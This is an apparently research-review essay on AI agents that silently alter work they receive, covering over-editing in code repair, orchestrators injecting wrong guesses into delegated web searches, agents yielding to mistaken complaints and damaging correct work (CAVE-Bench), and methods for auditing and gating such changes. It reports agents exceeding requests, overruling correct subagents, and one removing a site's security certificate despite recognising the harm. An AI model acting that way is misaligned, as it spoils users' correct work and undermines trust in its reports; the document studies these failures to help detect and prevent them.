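If a function has 100 tokens and the smallest fix replaces one of them, a repair that replaces 21 has an excess of 0.20. Zhu and colleagues calculated the excess only for repairs that passed the tests, so a model couldn't get a good score by leaving the bug in place. Three experienced developers also compared pairs of repairs and judged which was more faithful to the original. The measure matched the majority's choice in 97% of the decided cases.

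Models with high pass rates did not always keep their edits small. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning set to high, passed the tests on 82% of the problems, but its average excess was 0.299, more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. In one problem that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

The researchers then looked at the 530 working repairs by five frontier models that had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 drew up the categories and applied them, and one repair can fall into several:

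| What the repair did | Share of repairs |
|---|---|
| Added broad checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
| Solved the whole task again instead of patching the code | 63.2% |
| Changed the outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Added features, such as plots or reports | 23.6% |
| Added backup resources or fixed data | 3.2% |

These changes resemble ownership edits more than the errors in DELEGATE-52 do. It is as if the council asked the budgeting agent to correct one sum in the engineer's spreadsheet and the agent rebuilt the whole sheet. But many of the changes don't fully meet the definition of an ownership edit, because the rewritten code still gives the same result, just as rewording the engineer's note leaves her figure of 4.0 million unchanged. The repairs that changed outputs come closest to meeting it.

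It's also debatable whether the extra changes were unrequested, because the request ended with "Fix and complete my function" and a model could take "complete" as an invitation to add things. Some of the large repairs were also just different ways of fixing the bug. One reviewer audited 100 of them and found unnecessary edits in 82% of the clear cases and valid alternatives in the rest.

Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request reduced the average excess by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, across 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the extra changes had not been making the repairs more reliable. Larger models didn't consistently make smaller edits, and neither did models that reasoned for longer.

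Zhu and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller edits. In one version it learned to imitate the smallest fixes. In another it learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many repairs and training strengthens the ones that score well. A working repair scored 0.1 minus its excess and a failed one scored −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. The table shows the results on kinds of bug that were absent from the training:

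| Training | Passed the tests | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the smallest fixes | 45.8% | −0.008 |
| Learning to prefer smaller working repairs to larger ones | 78.7% | 0.092 |
| Reinforcement learning, scored on tests and excess | 78.2% | 0.050 |
| Reinforcement learning, scored on tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 |

The model that learned by imitation repaired 93.2% of the programs with familiar kinds of bug, but it had mostly memorized those kinds. Imitation also made the model much worse at programming in general, while reinforcement learning on tests and excess did not. This reinforcement learning also led to smaller edits on real bugs in Java, another programming language, although the 4B model fixed only about 7% of those bugs with or without the training.

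The last row of the table suggests a mundane cause for over-editing. Training may reward models for passing tests without penalizing unnecessary changes. Companies don't publish enough about how they train frontier models to confirm this, but it would explain the habit without anything like a planner's wish to leave a mark on the forecast.

### Guesses added to a request

An agent can also spoil a result by altering the question before anyone has answered it. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied this in web searches. An *orchestrator*, an agent that splits up a task and delegates the parts, received requests for several facts at once. It passed each part to an *executor*, a second copy of the same model that could search the web. For comparison, a single agent with the same search tools answered the whole request.

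The requests were for the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, the growth rates of national economies, and the launch years of products. Some of the facts were older than the models' training data and others were newer. The models, all now old, were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B.

On the older facts, the single agent and the orchestrators that had to delegate were both right 77% of the time on average. On the newer facts, the single agent's accuracy was 75% and the orchestrators' was 66%.

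The gap exists partly because the orchestrators added details to the requests. In the book task, the user gave a list of titles without saying what kind of work they were, and GPT-5 usually specified the kind when it passed the request to the executor. When it had to delegate, 93% of these additions were correct for the older books but only 6% for the new ones. For example, the user asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, and GPT-5 told the executor to find the release year of a song of that name by the band Lord Huron. The executor answered 2015, which is correct for the song.

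In another case, GPT-5 described the 2026 novel *The Calamity Club* as a film. The executor came across the novel three times in its search results, but it still looked for a film, found none, and guessed 1913. The orchestrator gave that year to the user.

The user had left a gap, and the orchestrator filled it by guessing from memory, which works when the model knows the title. In one case, an orchestrator named the author of an older book called *Sebring*, which helped the executor find the right one. An instruction never to add anything would also prevent this kind of help.

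The additions cause the same difficulty as a silent revision, although they aren't strictly ownership edits, since the user gave no value for the orchestrator to replace. The executor can't tell the user's words from the orchestrator's. If the council asks what the Mill Road repair will cost and the budgeting agent asks a colleague for "the cost of resurfacing Mill Road", the colleague can't know that the council meant the bridge. An orchestrator could forward the user's exact words and label its own guess as a guess, though Stojanovska and colleagues did not test this.

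Guesses explain only part of the gap. GPT-5's accuracy fell most on recent growth rates, from 89% as a single agent to 35% when it had to delegate. Executors often couldn't open a web page and didn't tell the orchestrator, which then sent more requests that hit the same problem. An instruction to report such failures raised GPT-5's accuracy only to 44%, and it made gpt-oss-120b less accurate.

In the same experiment, one executor correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator concluded "Subagent is wrong" and replaced the year with its own answer, 2022. It had no new information and had found no error in the executor's work, so this was an ownership edit.

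The orchestrators challenged only 0.3% of the correct answers about older facts and 0.2% of those about newer ones. More often they sent the same question out again, which wastes effort but doesn't replace the answer. They had good reason to defer, because they had no search tools of their own and were told that the executors specialized in factual questions. An agent that receives a forecast, where nobody can look up the right answer, might make changes more readily.

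### Correct work undone after a mistaken complaint

Agents may change correct work much more often if someone complains about it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in six areas, including programming, file management and banking. In each task the work is correct, but the agent receives mistaken feedback that links the work to a later problem without saying what to change. The agent has records that support the work but can't reach the facts that would settle the question, for example because they are on another company's system. It should therefore leave the work unchanged and ask for the missing evidence.

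The researchers measured the damage by running a fixed series of ordinary events on whatever the agent left behind. In one task, the correct work is a program that divides bills without losing a cent, and the events are 17 bills to divide. If the agent's change makes the program fail on five of them, the harm is 5/17, or 29%.

The researchers ran 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model work on files and run commands. Across all models, about 37% of runs did some damage to correct work. The share ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7, with Claude Opus 5 at 19.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 48.2%. It also depended on the program used to run the model. For example, Grok 4.5 damaged correct work in 27% of its runs in Claude Code and in 43% in OpenCode, a similar program.

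In most of these runs, the agents were yielding to pressure. In about two-thirds of the runs with damage, the agent accepted the blame and made little or no proper use of the evidence for its work. In another fifth, it cited the evidence but still damaged the work. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol was managing a website's security certificate. It recognized that it had no replacement and that removing the certificate would cut off secure access to the site, but it removed the certificate anyway. The models that called a statistic suspicious and still relied on it likewise failed to act on a problem they had noticed.

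In some tasks, the only doubts about the work came from the agent's own notes. The average harm in those tasks was 8.5%, compared with 37.8% in tasks where someone blamed the agent directly. The two groups contained different tasks, which may explain part of the gap, but the comparison also suggests that the agents had no strong general tendency to revise finished work.

### Their own work and inherited work

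CAVE-Bench also offers a rough test of whether ownership explains such changes. If a simple ownership explanation is right, an agent will defend work it did itself and more readily change work it received. In 193 of the tasks, the agent did the work itself and then received the complaint in the same session. In the other 172, it started with finished work and the saved evidence for it.

The agents damaged work they had just finished in 38.5% of runs and inherited work in 34.6%. The gap was much larger for some strong models. Qwen-3.8-Max damaged its own work in 26.9% of runs and inherited work in 7.6%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 17.5% and 6.4%.

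The agents damaged their own work more often than inherited work, which is weak evidence against a simple ownership explanation. The damage to their own work was slightly less severe, with average harm about one percentage point lower, and the four models with the worst overall scores damaged inherited work more often. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, and some of the "inherited" work was nominally the agent's own, from an earlier session it no longer fully remembered.

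The comparison is therefore partly between fresh work and documented work. Saved evidence may have protected the inherited work by giving the agent something definite to weigh against the complaint. If so, the engineer could protect her estimate of 4.0 million by sending her reasons with it. But the researchers didn't vary the evidence separately, so their results can't confirm this.

### Automatic checks and remedies

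Mistaken feedback can also come from a part of the system meant to catch errors. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026), agents working on spreadsheets could hand certain decisions to a separate component called Jev, including whether their output was acceptable. With this check, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, while the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 87.9% to 81.1%. The check also lowered the success rates of the other four models tested. In one of GPT-6.1 Sol's tasks, Jev rejected a spreadsheet because of cells that were blank on purpose.

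Mao and colleagues tried three ways of protecting correct work. The first is a written rule that the agent must present new evidence that others can check before it undoes verified work. The second is a block on irreversible actions, which lifts when the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms the action a second time. The third applies the block only when the agent's recent messages suggest that it is accepting blame wrongly or ignoring evidence. The table combines results for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four agent programs:

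| Remedy | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% | 34.4% |
| Written evidence rule | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.4% |
| Block on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Block triggered by warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% | 8.9% |

The written rule did nearly as well as the blocks, even though the agent could still break it. It is also the easiest to adopt, because it takes only a few sentences in the agent's instructions. The third remedy had the best results on damage, but it relied on warning signals built for this benchmark, which might work less well elsewhere.

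Every complaint in CAVE-Bench was mistaken, so an agent that never changed anything would have done no damage. The tests therefore can't show how often these remedies would stop an agent from fixing a real error. The written rule would allow many warranted revisions, because it requires the kind of evidence that justifies them. But if the finance officer is right that 4.0 million is too high and the proof is in a contractor's files, an agent following the rule would keep the wrong figure until someone sent the proof.

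## Detecting unwarranted changes

Suppose the council's auditor finds that the engineer sent 4.0 million and the budgeting agent forwarded 4.1 million without giving a reason. This may be an ownership edit, or the agent may have had information that it didn't write down. The auditor can't tell which from the final bill. If the engineer's errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.5 million, raising her figure by 0.1 million for no reason brings it closer to the true cost about 46% of the time.

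A single change to an estimate therefore rarely proves anything. With a record such as the invoice total, an auditor can check the document and see that a change was wrong, though not why the agent made it. With estimates, the auditor has to look for patterns across many changes.

### Comparing versions and keeping a record

The simplest check is to compare the figure an agent received with the figure it sent. The auditor needs copies of both, stored where the agent can't alter them. The comparison catches every silent revision of a number, but it also catches copying errors and rounding, and it doesn't show which of the three caused a difference.

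A provenance record adds the source of each figure. The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV DM* is a standard format for such records. It describes pieces of data, the activities that produced them, and the people or programs responsible. It can represent a chain of delegation, as in its example of a programmer who acts for a researcher, who acts for a funder. It can also mark one version of a report as a revision of another and identify who wrote the record itself, which matters because an agent that logs its own changes may leave some out.

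Such a record still may not explain a change. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) notes that ordinary provenance can show that one task used another's output, but not why the work took that path. It recommends recording the AI's decisions explicitly. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C format to do this, linking each decision to the prompt, the model's response and the data behind it. In its example, GPT-4o chooses the control settings for each layer on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and every choice influences the next. If a layer comes out badly, an engineer can trace the choice back to its inputs and forward to the layers it affected. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

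The most useful part of the record for finding ownership edits is the list of what the agent saw. If the budgeting agent saw only the engineer's report and price list, it probably had no information that she lacked, so only an error in her work could justify the change. This inference isn't certain, because a language model also has information from its training. If the list includes a newer steel price, the agent may or may not have used it.

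The record should also cover the software that runs the agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had stopped the agent in charge, and in 25 of those the software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. People who had earlier labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the stopped one for the failure in 21 of those 25.

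### Scoring the estimate before and after each step

Value-added accounting judges each step in a process by how much it improves the result. It comes from business forecasting, where Gilliland proposed it as "Forecast Value Added" in *Alternative Metrics for Forecasting Performance* (2003). Companies including Intel and Nestlé have used it, and Fildes and colleagues applied the same idea when they analyzed 147,000 forecasts.

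As Gilliland explains in *FVA* (2013), a company needs three numbers for each product and period: the forecast before the step, the forecast after it, and the actual sales. For 100 products over 52 weeks, that makes 5,200 rows. He gives this example of the resulting report:

| Step | Average error | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales | 50% | |
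| Statistical forecast | 40% | 10 points better |
| Final forecast, after managers' changes | 42% | 2 points worse |

The naive forecast is a baseline, like the placebo in a drug trial. In this example, the software improves on it and the managers then undo part of the improvement. Gilliland's *20 Years of FVA* (2023) describes the purpose of FVA as finding waste, meaning activities that neither improve accuracy nor reduce bias.

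The mattress company Tempur-Pedic used to require its salespeople to adjust every statistical forecast. A manager replaced that rule with a challenge to beat "the nerd in the corner", who produced the computer forecasts. According to Gilliland, people then made fewer frivolous changes. The evidence is anecdotal, but a prompt that tells an agent to refine every figure it receives could similarly lead to unnecessary changes.

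Averages can also hide large differences between products. At Newell Rubbermaid, the statistical forecast was five points more accurate than the naive one on average, but considerably less accurate for many products. Gilliland warns that some differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, applied the method to chains of three AI agents. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak stored every answer and compared it with the correct one. These are the rates at which each model repaired or corrupted the answer it received:

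| Model | Executor: repair | Executor: corruption | Critic: repair | Critic: corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27% | 0.25% | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01% | 0.25% | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | 2.28% | 1.33% | 5.20% | 0.89% |

Barrak concludes that Claude is an excellent executor, but part of Claude's advantage may come from having had more errors to repair. In one of its three arrangements as executor, Claude followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, which got 40% of the questions wrong on one set of exam problems. Gemini never followed GPT-4o as executor. A fairer comparison would give every receiver the same inherited answers. Barrak also doesn't make clear whether the percentages are shares of all answers or only of those the model could have repaired or corrupted. The models are old, and the method needs an answer key, which a working budget doesn't have.

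Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, raises the more basic objection that the method can't confirm that a forecast improved because of the insight behind a change. In his view, it therefore finds only lucky and unlucky tweaks. The article began as a critique on the website of Lokad, a company that sells forecasting software, and it argues for automated forecasts over manual changes. Doherty is right about any single change, and a good score doesn't verify the reason given for it. But groundless changes won't consistently move estimates towards the outcome over hundreds of forecasts. If an agent's changes do, they contain information, even if its explanation of them is wrong.

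### The slope test

A comparison of average errors needs a small extension to distinguish an agent that knows nothing new from one that overreacts to good information.

Let *s* be the sender's error, measured as the outcome minus the inherited estimate, so it is positive when the estimate was too low. Let *v* be the revision, which is the new figure minus the inherited one. The error left after the revision is *s* − *v*, and its square is

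(*s* − *v*)² = *s*² − 2*sv* + *v*².

Added up over many revisions, the squared error therefore changes by Σ*v*² − 2Σ*sv*. This is negative, meaning that the revisions helped, exactly when

Σ*sv* / Σ*v*² > ½.

The left side is the slope of the least-squares line through the origin that predicts the sender's error from the revision. So revisions reduce squared error only if the slope exceeds one half. If the slope is positive but below one half, the revisions point in the right direction on the whole but are so large that they increase squared error.

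Suppose the agent revised the estimates for five bridges, with amounts in hundreds of thousands:

| Bridge | Revision *v* | Sender's error *s* | *sv* | *v*² | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| D | +2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| E | −2 | +1 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | | | 2 | 14 | 6 | 16 |

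The slope is 2/14, or about 0.14, and the revisions raise the total squared error from 6 to 16. Keeping only that fraction of each revision, one seventh, would have minimised the total at 5.7, slightly below the original 6. This fraction is the same quantity as Tiwari and colleagues' best fraction for moving a forecast towards a model's, applied here to changes that an agent actually made.

A slope of 1 means the revisions were the right size on average, and a higher slope means they were too small. Between 0.5 and 1, they were too large but still improved the estimates. Between 0 and 0.5, the agent had some information but moved the estimates so far that it made them worse. Ownership edits would produce a slope near zero, because changes made without grounds are unrelated to the sender's error.

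The line has to go through the origin. An ordinary regression also fits a constant, so if the engineer's estimates were always too low and the agent sensibly raised them all, the constant would absorb that correction and the slope would not reflect it.

Large revisions dominate the slope because each revision is weighted by the square of its size. An agent that makes a few well-founded large revisions and many groundless small ones could easily pass. The auditor should therefore calculate separate slopes for small and large revisions, and for upward and downward ones, because these differed so much among human planners.

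Economists use related tests of *forecast encompassing*, which check whether one forecast already contains all the useful information in another, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) starts from the average product of the first forecast's error and the difference between the two forecasts' errors. That difference equals the revision, so the product is the *sv* in the slope. An encompassing test checks whether the slope could be zero, but the council also needs to know whether it is above one half.

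### How many changes the test needs

Five revisions are far too few to judge whether the agent's changes help. If the leftover errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the slope in the example runs from −0.74 to 1.03, so the agent's revisions could be worthless, harmful or exactly the right size.

The number of revisions needed depends mostly on their size. Suppose the sender's typical error is *S*, the typical revision is *V*, and the revisions contain no information. Showing that the slope is below one half by two standard errors then takes roughly 16(*S*/*V*)² revisions. If *S* is 0.5 million, that is about 16 revisions of 0.5 million each, or about 400 of 0.1 million. Small ownership edits are the hardest to detect, though each does little damage. Bridges affected by the same jump in steel prices provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated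 bridges.

### Other limits of outcomes

Outcomes may arrive years later or never, and the missing ones may differ from the rest. If the council cancels repairs that look too expensive, the auditor never learns whether the agent's largest increases were accurate. A revision can also influence the outcome it is checked against. If contractors see 4.6 million in the budget, they may bid close to 4.6 million, and the slope will make the agent look better informed than it was.

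When an agent revises only hard cases, comparing revised with unrevised estimates can make helpful revisions look harmful. Suppose it revises estimates only for unusually damaged bridges and cuts their typical error from 1.0 to 0.8 million, while the estimates it leaves alone are typically off by 0.4 million. Someone comparing the two groups would conclude that the revisions doubled the error. The slope test avoids this mistake because it compares each revised estimate with the original. But its result applies only to the kind of case the agent chose to revise, and it does not detect errors in estimates the agent passed on unchanged.

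Some revisions also serve a purpose other than accuracy. The retailer's planners who added a safety margin to sales forecasts would fail the slope test even if the margin saved money. Doherty likewise criticises value-added accounting for putting accuracy ahead of financial cost. Before scoring a change, the auditor needs to find out what the figure was meant to represent.

### Planting correct figures

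A tester who can't wait for outcomes can give the agent figures already known to be correct and count how many it changes. Mao and colleagues used this approach to test for mistaken complaints about correct work. The count measures corruption directly, provided the figures look like ordinary work, because an agent that recognises a test might behave differently. The tester also has to keep the planted figures out of the real budget.

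In a test for unwarranted changes, a correct estimate is best defined as one that follows from the material in the file by a stated method, with nothing in the file that would justify a change. The final cost of an old bridge repair is a worse standard, because the evidence available before the repair may have pointed to a different figure, and an agent that followed that evidence would have made a warranted revision. The final cost may also have been in the model's training data.

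The tester should mix planted errors in with the correct figures, so that an agent can't get a perfect score by passing everything through. The tester can then calculate the corruption rate (the share of correct figures the agent changes) and the repair rate (the share of planted errors it fixes). The samples have to be fairly large. If an agent leaves all 60 correct figures unchanged, the tester can rule out only corruption rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence.

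### Changing the label or asking again

Planted figures show how often an agent spoils correct work, but not why. To find the cause, a tester can use a matched control, changing one thing and holding everything else fixed.

To test whether ownership affects revisions, the tester could send the 4.0 million estimate many times with the same supporting material, labelled sometimes as the engineer's, sometimes as another agent's, and sometimes as the budgeting agent's own. If the agent changes the figure more often when it is labelled as somebody else's, the label is causing some of the changes. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that language models judged the same action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented it. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so a test that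 changes only a written label could miss the bias. That may also be relevant to Gong and colleagues' finding that labels made no significant difference to how often models lost correct answers.

The tester can also run a second pass with no new information. Suppose the agent changes 4.0 million to 4.1 million, and a fresh session with the same file then changes that to 4.2 million. The file can't justify both changes unless one session found an error the other missed. Language models' outputs vary between runs, so the tester has to repeat each pass several times. Random changes will go in both directions, while an agent with a habit of adding something will keep moving the estimate the same way.

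A tester can give an agent new information in one group of cases and none in another. If the agent changes 30% of the estimates in the first group and 25% in the second, most of its changes probably don't depend on the new information. Some of the changes in the second group may correct real errors, so the tester needs to check them before calling them unwarranted.

Matched controls also help when an agent changes an estimate to 4.1 million first and then looks in the file for a reason. Requiring the reason before the figure makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, since the agent may already favour a number when it writes the reason. A better test is to remove the evidence the agent cited. If the agent cited a report on steel prices but still writes 4.1 million without it, the change probably didn't depend on the report. The test can miss the influence of a reason if another reason was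 enough to produce the same change, and it doesn't show whether a reason is a good one.

### Estimating from finished runs

The newest methods use *traces*, the logs of completed runs, to try to infer whether an agent corrected the estimate it received or made it worse. They don't need the outcome of the case being checked, although most need known answers for training.

An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, treats a sender's error as a kind of contamination, so a less reliable sender can never make the receiver look safer. IE-Prop, from Ganguly and colleagues, allows for repair as well. It reads the task, the sender's message and the receiver's output, and assigns the exchange two effects on the receiver's chance of being wrong: one that applies if the sender was right and one that applies if the sender was wrong. It then weights them by the estimated probability *q* that the sender was wrong:

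log-odds of a receiver error = *b* + (1 − *q*)*δ*₀ + *qδ*₁.

Here *b* is the evidence from the receiver alone, such as how uncertain it was, *δ*₀ is the effect if the sender was right, and *δ*₁ is the effect if the sender was wrong. Suppose *b* is −1, which alone gives a 27% chance of error. The receiver has replaced the sender's answer, and the model gives this exchange a *δ*₀ of +2 and a *δ*₁ of −1. The receiver's chance of error then rises to 67% if the sender had a 10% chance of being wrong, but falls to 20% if the sender had an 80% chance of being wrong.

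Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on chains and teams of four agents, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They scored it by how often it ranked a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one. On mathematics and medical questions, it beat an estimator that read only the receiver's text in 46 of 54 comparisons. But in simple chains of the largest model, PropUQ-MAS scored higher than IE-Prop in four of six comparisons.

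In the result closest to the budgeting agent's situation, the sender had answered medical questions correctly. IE-Prop still distinguished receivers that stayed right from those that went wrong, with scores of 0.68, 0.72 and 0.88 from the smallest model to the largest. An auditor could use IE-Prop's estimates to choose which handoffs to inspect. But it estimates whether an answer is wrong, not whether a change was justified, and the effects it learns are associations rather than causes. It also runs only after the receiver has finished, so it can't prevent the change.

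A language model can also read a trace and explain what went wrong. Wang and colleagues had Claude do this for 95 failed runs. In 68 of them (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on the contradiction in only 7 of those. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. Claude judged that keeping the source of each stored fact would have been the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other measure. In most of these runs, an agent had made something up.

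Nobody checked a sample of Claude's annotations against human ones, but some runs had an earlier human label for where the error began, and Claude's label was within one step of it in 59% of those runs. The study also included only failed runs. Successful runs may contain just as much ignored evidence, so an auditor can't yet treat ignored evidence as a warning sign.

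## Who may overrule an estimate: catching errors against spoiling correct work

Even if the budgeting agent's past changes have mostly improved the engineer's estimates, the council still has to decide what the agent may do the next time it disagrees with her. The council could let the agent replace her figure, replace it only on certain grounds, or only advise. Having a better estimate doesn't by itself give the agent the authority to make it binding, and a reviewer that is harmless as an adviser can do harm once it has the power to overrule.

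In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A second copy of the model reviewed each solution, and the solver could revise any answer the reviewer rejected. The reviewer rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers. The solver kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong answers. Accuracy still rose to 58%, though a gain that small could be chance. If the solver had obeyed every mistaken rejection and spoiled all 18 answers, accuracy would have fallen to 43%.

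### The break-even for one reviewer

As before, *a* is the share of estimates that are right beforehand, *r* the repair rate and *c* the corruption rate. A review improves accuracy when its repairs outnumber its corruptions:

(1 − *a*)*r* > *ac*.

Adding (1 − *a*)*c* to both sides turns the right side into *c*, so the condition becomes

1 − *a* > *c* / (*r* + *c*).

The left side is the share of estimates that are wrong. A reviewer that repairs 60% of wrong estimates and spoils 10% of right ones therefore helps only if more than 0.1/0.7, or about 14%, of the estimates are wrong. If 20 estimates in 100 are wrong, it repairs 12 and spoils 8, but if only 10 are wrong, it repairs 6 and spoils 9.

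*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses the same condition as a multiplier. The repair rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate when 75% of the inputs are right, and more than 19 times when 95% are right. At 95%, a reviewer that spoils more than one in 19 right answers does net harm even if it repairs every error.

Reitich also showed how much the rates depend on which model helps which. Two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each answered 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again with the other's worked solution in view. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones. At those rates, seeing Mistral's solutions would have raised Llama's accuracy only if more than 41% of Llama's original answers had been wrong, and only 16% were. Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right ones.

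A repair rate of 60% is optimistic for many tasks. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers told five models which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, corrected 41% of them, while guessing among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%. At that 41% repair rate and a corruption rate of 10%, the break-even rises to about 20%.

A more selective reviewer can lower the break-even. In *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), a general request to verify answers to financial questions repaired 8.1% of the requirements the drafts had missed and damaged 6.7% of those they had met, for a break-even of 45%. A method that first probed each draft, and attempted a repair only if the probe indicated a problem, repaired 14.6% and damaged 2.1%, for a break-even of 13%.

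Studies conflict on whether review helps or hurts, so an agent can't assume either in advance. Zhang found that asking a model to reconsider its answers lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, but *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports gains on every benchmark when the results of five models were pooled. Each further round of review puts correct work at risk again, so it needs a fresh calculation. In one setting in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), five fixed rounds of repair cut the share of valid plans from 72.7% to 9.7%.

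### Unequal costs

The two mistakes may not be equally bad. Let *k* be the cost of spoiling a right estimate divided by the cost of missing a wrong one. The review then pays when

1 − *a* > *kc* / (*r* + *kc*).

For the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 10% of correct estimates, the break-even error rate rises from 14% to 33% if spoiling a correct estimate is three times as bad as missing an error, and falls to 5% if it is a third as bad.

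Suppose the engineer also sets a weight limit for the bridge, and the agent's changes nearly always lower it. A needless reduction keeps some lorries off the bridge, while a missed error could cause the bridge to collapse, so *k* is well below 1. *k* may be above 1 for the repair estimate if the agent's figure goes out under the engineer's name, because readers will then trust the figure more than they should.

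*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same accounting to complaints about an agent's work, some of which are mistaken. A method that gives in to fewer mistaken complaints and acts on more valid ones is better, however serious each kind of mistake is. If it improves on only one of the two, the choice depends on how serious each mistake is, so a single accuracy score isn't enough to decide. Zhang also includes a penalty for the review itself, which matters most when nearly all the inputs are right and there is little to gain from reviewing them.

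### Authority that depends on proof

Ali tested the effect of changing a reviewer's authority while keeping the reviewer's opinion the same. Each of the 96 tasks had seven options and seven fictional parties who wanted different policies. An option was allowed only if it lay within a set distance of what one protected party wanted. The best allowed option was the one closest overall to what all seven parties wanted.

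The reviewer received one of three kinds of proposal: the best option, one that broke the limit, or one that met the limit but wasn't the best. Ali then applied two rules to each review. Under *broad authority*, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the proposal if the software could read it. Under the *evidence gate*, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the review correctly showed that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not. A program checked the reviewer's values against the task data.

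Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B acted as reviewers. Under broad authority, each spoiled 85 of the 96 correct proposals. The gate made that impossible by design, and it didn't reduce the number of rule-breaking proposals that ended up as the best option. It also prevented improvements to proposals that met the limit, but these were rare even under broad authority, which turned only 2 (Qwen) and 6 (Mistral) of those 96 proposals into the best option.

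The gate cost much more in a second set of 96 tasks, where the options were portfolios of public projects. A portfolio had to stay within a budget and serve enough people from a protected group, and the best was the one with the largest public benefit. The table shows how the gate changed the share of tasks that ended with the best option, in percentage points:

| | Proposal was the best | Proposal broke a limit | Proposal was allowed but improvable |
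|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policies, Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios, Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios, Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

The better rule therefore depends on the mix of proposals. Among portfolios that break no limit, the gate is better only if more than 46% of them (Qwen) or 68% (Mistral) are already the best. For policies, the thresholds are 2% and 7%.

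Ali also let the models make their own policy proposals, few of which were the best option. With Qwen, broad authority still did harm. It corrected 2 proposals but spoiled 7 of the 8 correct ones, while the gate corrected 1 and spoiled none. With Mistral, broad authority corrected 6 and spoiled 4, and the gate did not change the number of best choices.

The original form always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged changes even though the reviewer could recommend the existing proposal. Ali therefore added an explicit choice to retain, replace or escalate, and tested it on 48 correct policy proposals, 48 that could be improved and 48 that broke the limit. The new choice made Qwen too reluctant to change proposals. It kept all the correct ones, but improved none of the improvable ones and fixed only 27 of those that broke the limit. Mistral remained far too willing to make changes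 and replaced all the correct proposals with worse ones, though it also found the best option for 30 of the improvable ones. Neither model ever escalated.

Both models are small, and Ali ran them in a compressed form. A current frontier model would probably spoil far fewer correct proposals, which would weaken the case for a gate. Unlike the council's budget, the tasks also had a best answer that a program could compute.

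A gate would work well for the engineer's arithmetic. The budgeting agent could replace her total if it listed the items and a program confirmed that they add up to something else. A gate would work less well for a rise in steel prices, because no program can easily confirm how much the repair cost should change. Almost no estimate is exactly right, so most of her estimates resemble Ali's improvable proposals, where a gate prevents the most improvement.

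### Errors that don't change the answer

Proof of an error may not justify changing the figure. If the engineer left out 2,000 for traffic signs, her estimate of 4.0 million is still correct to one decimal place.

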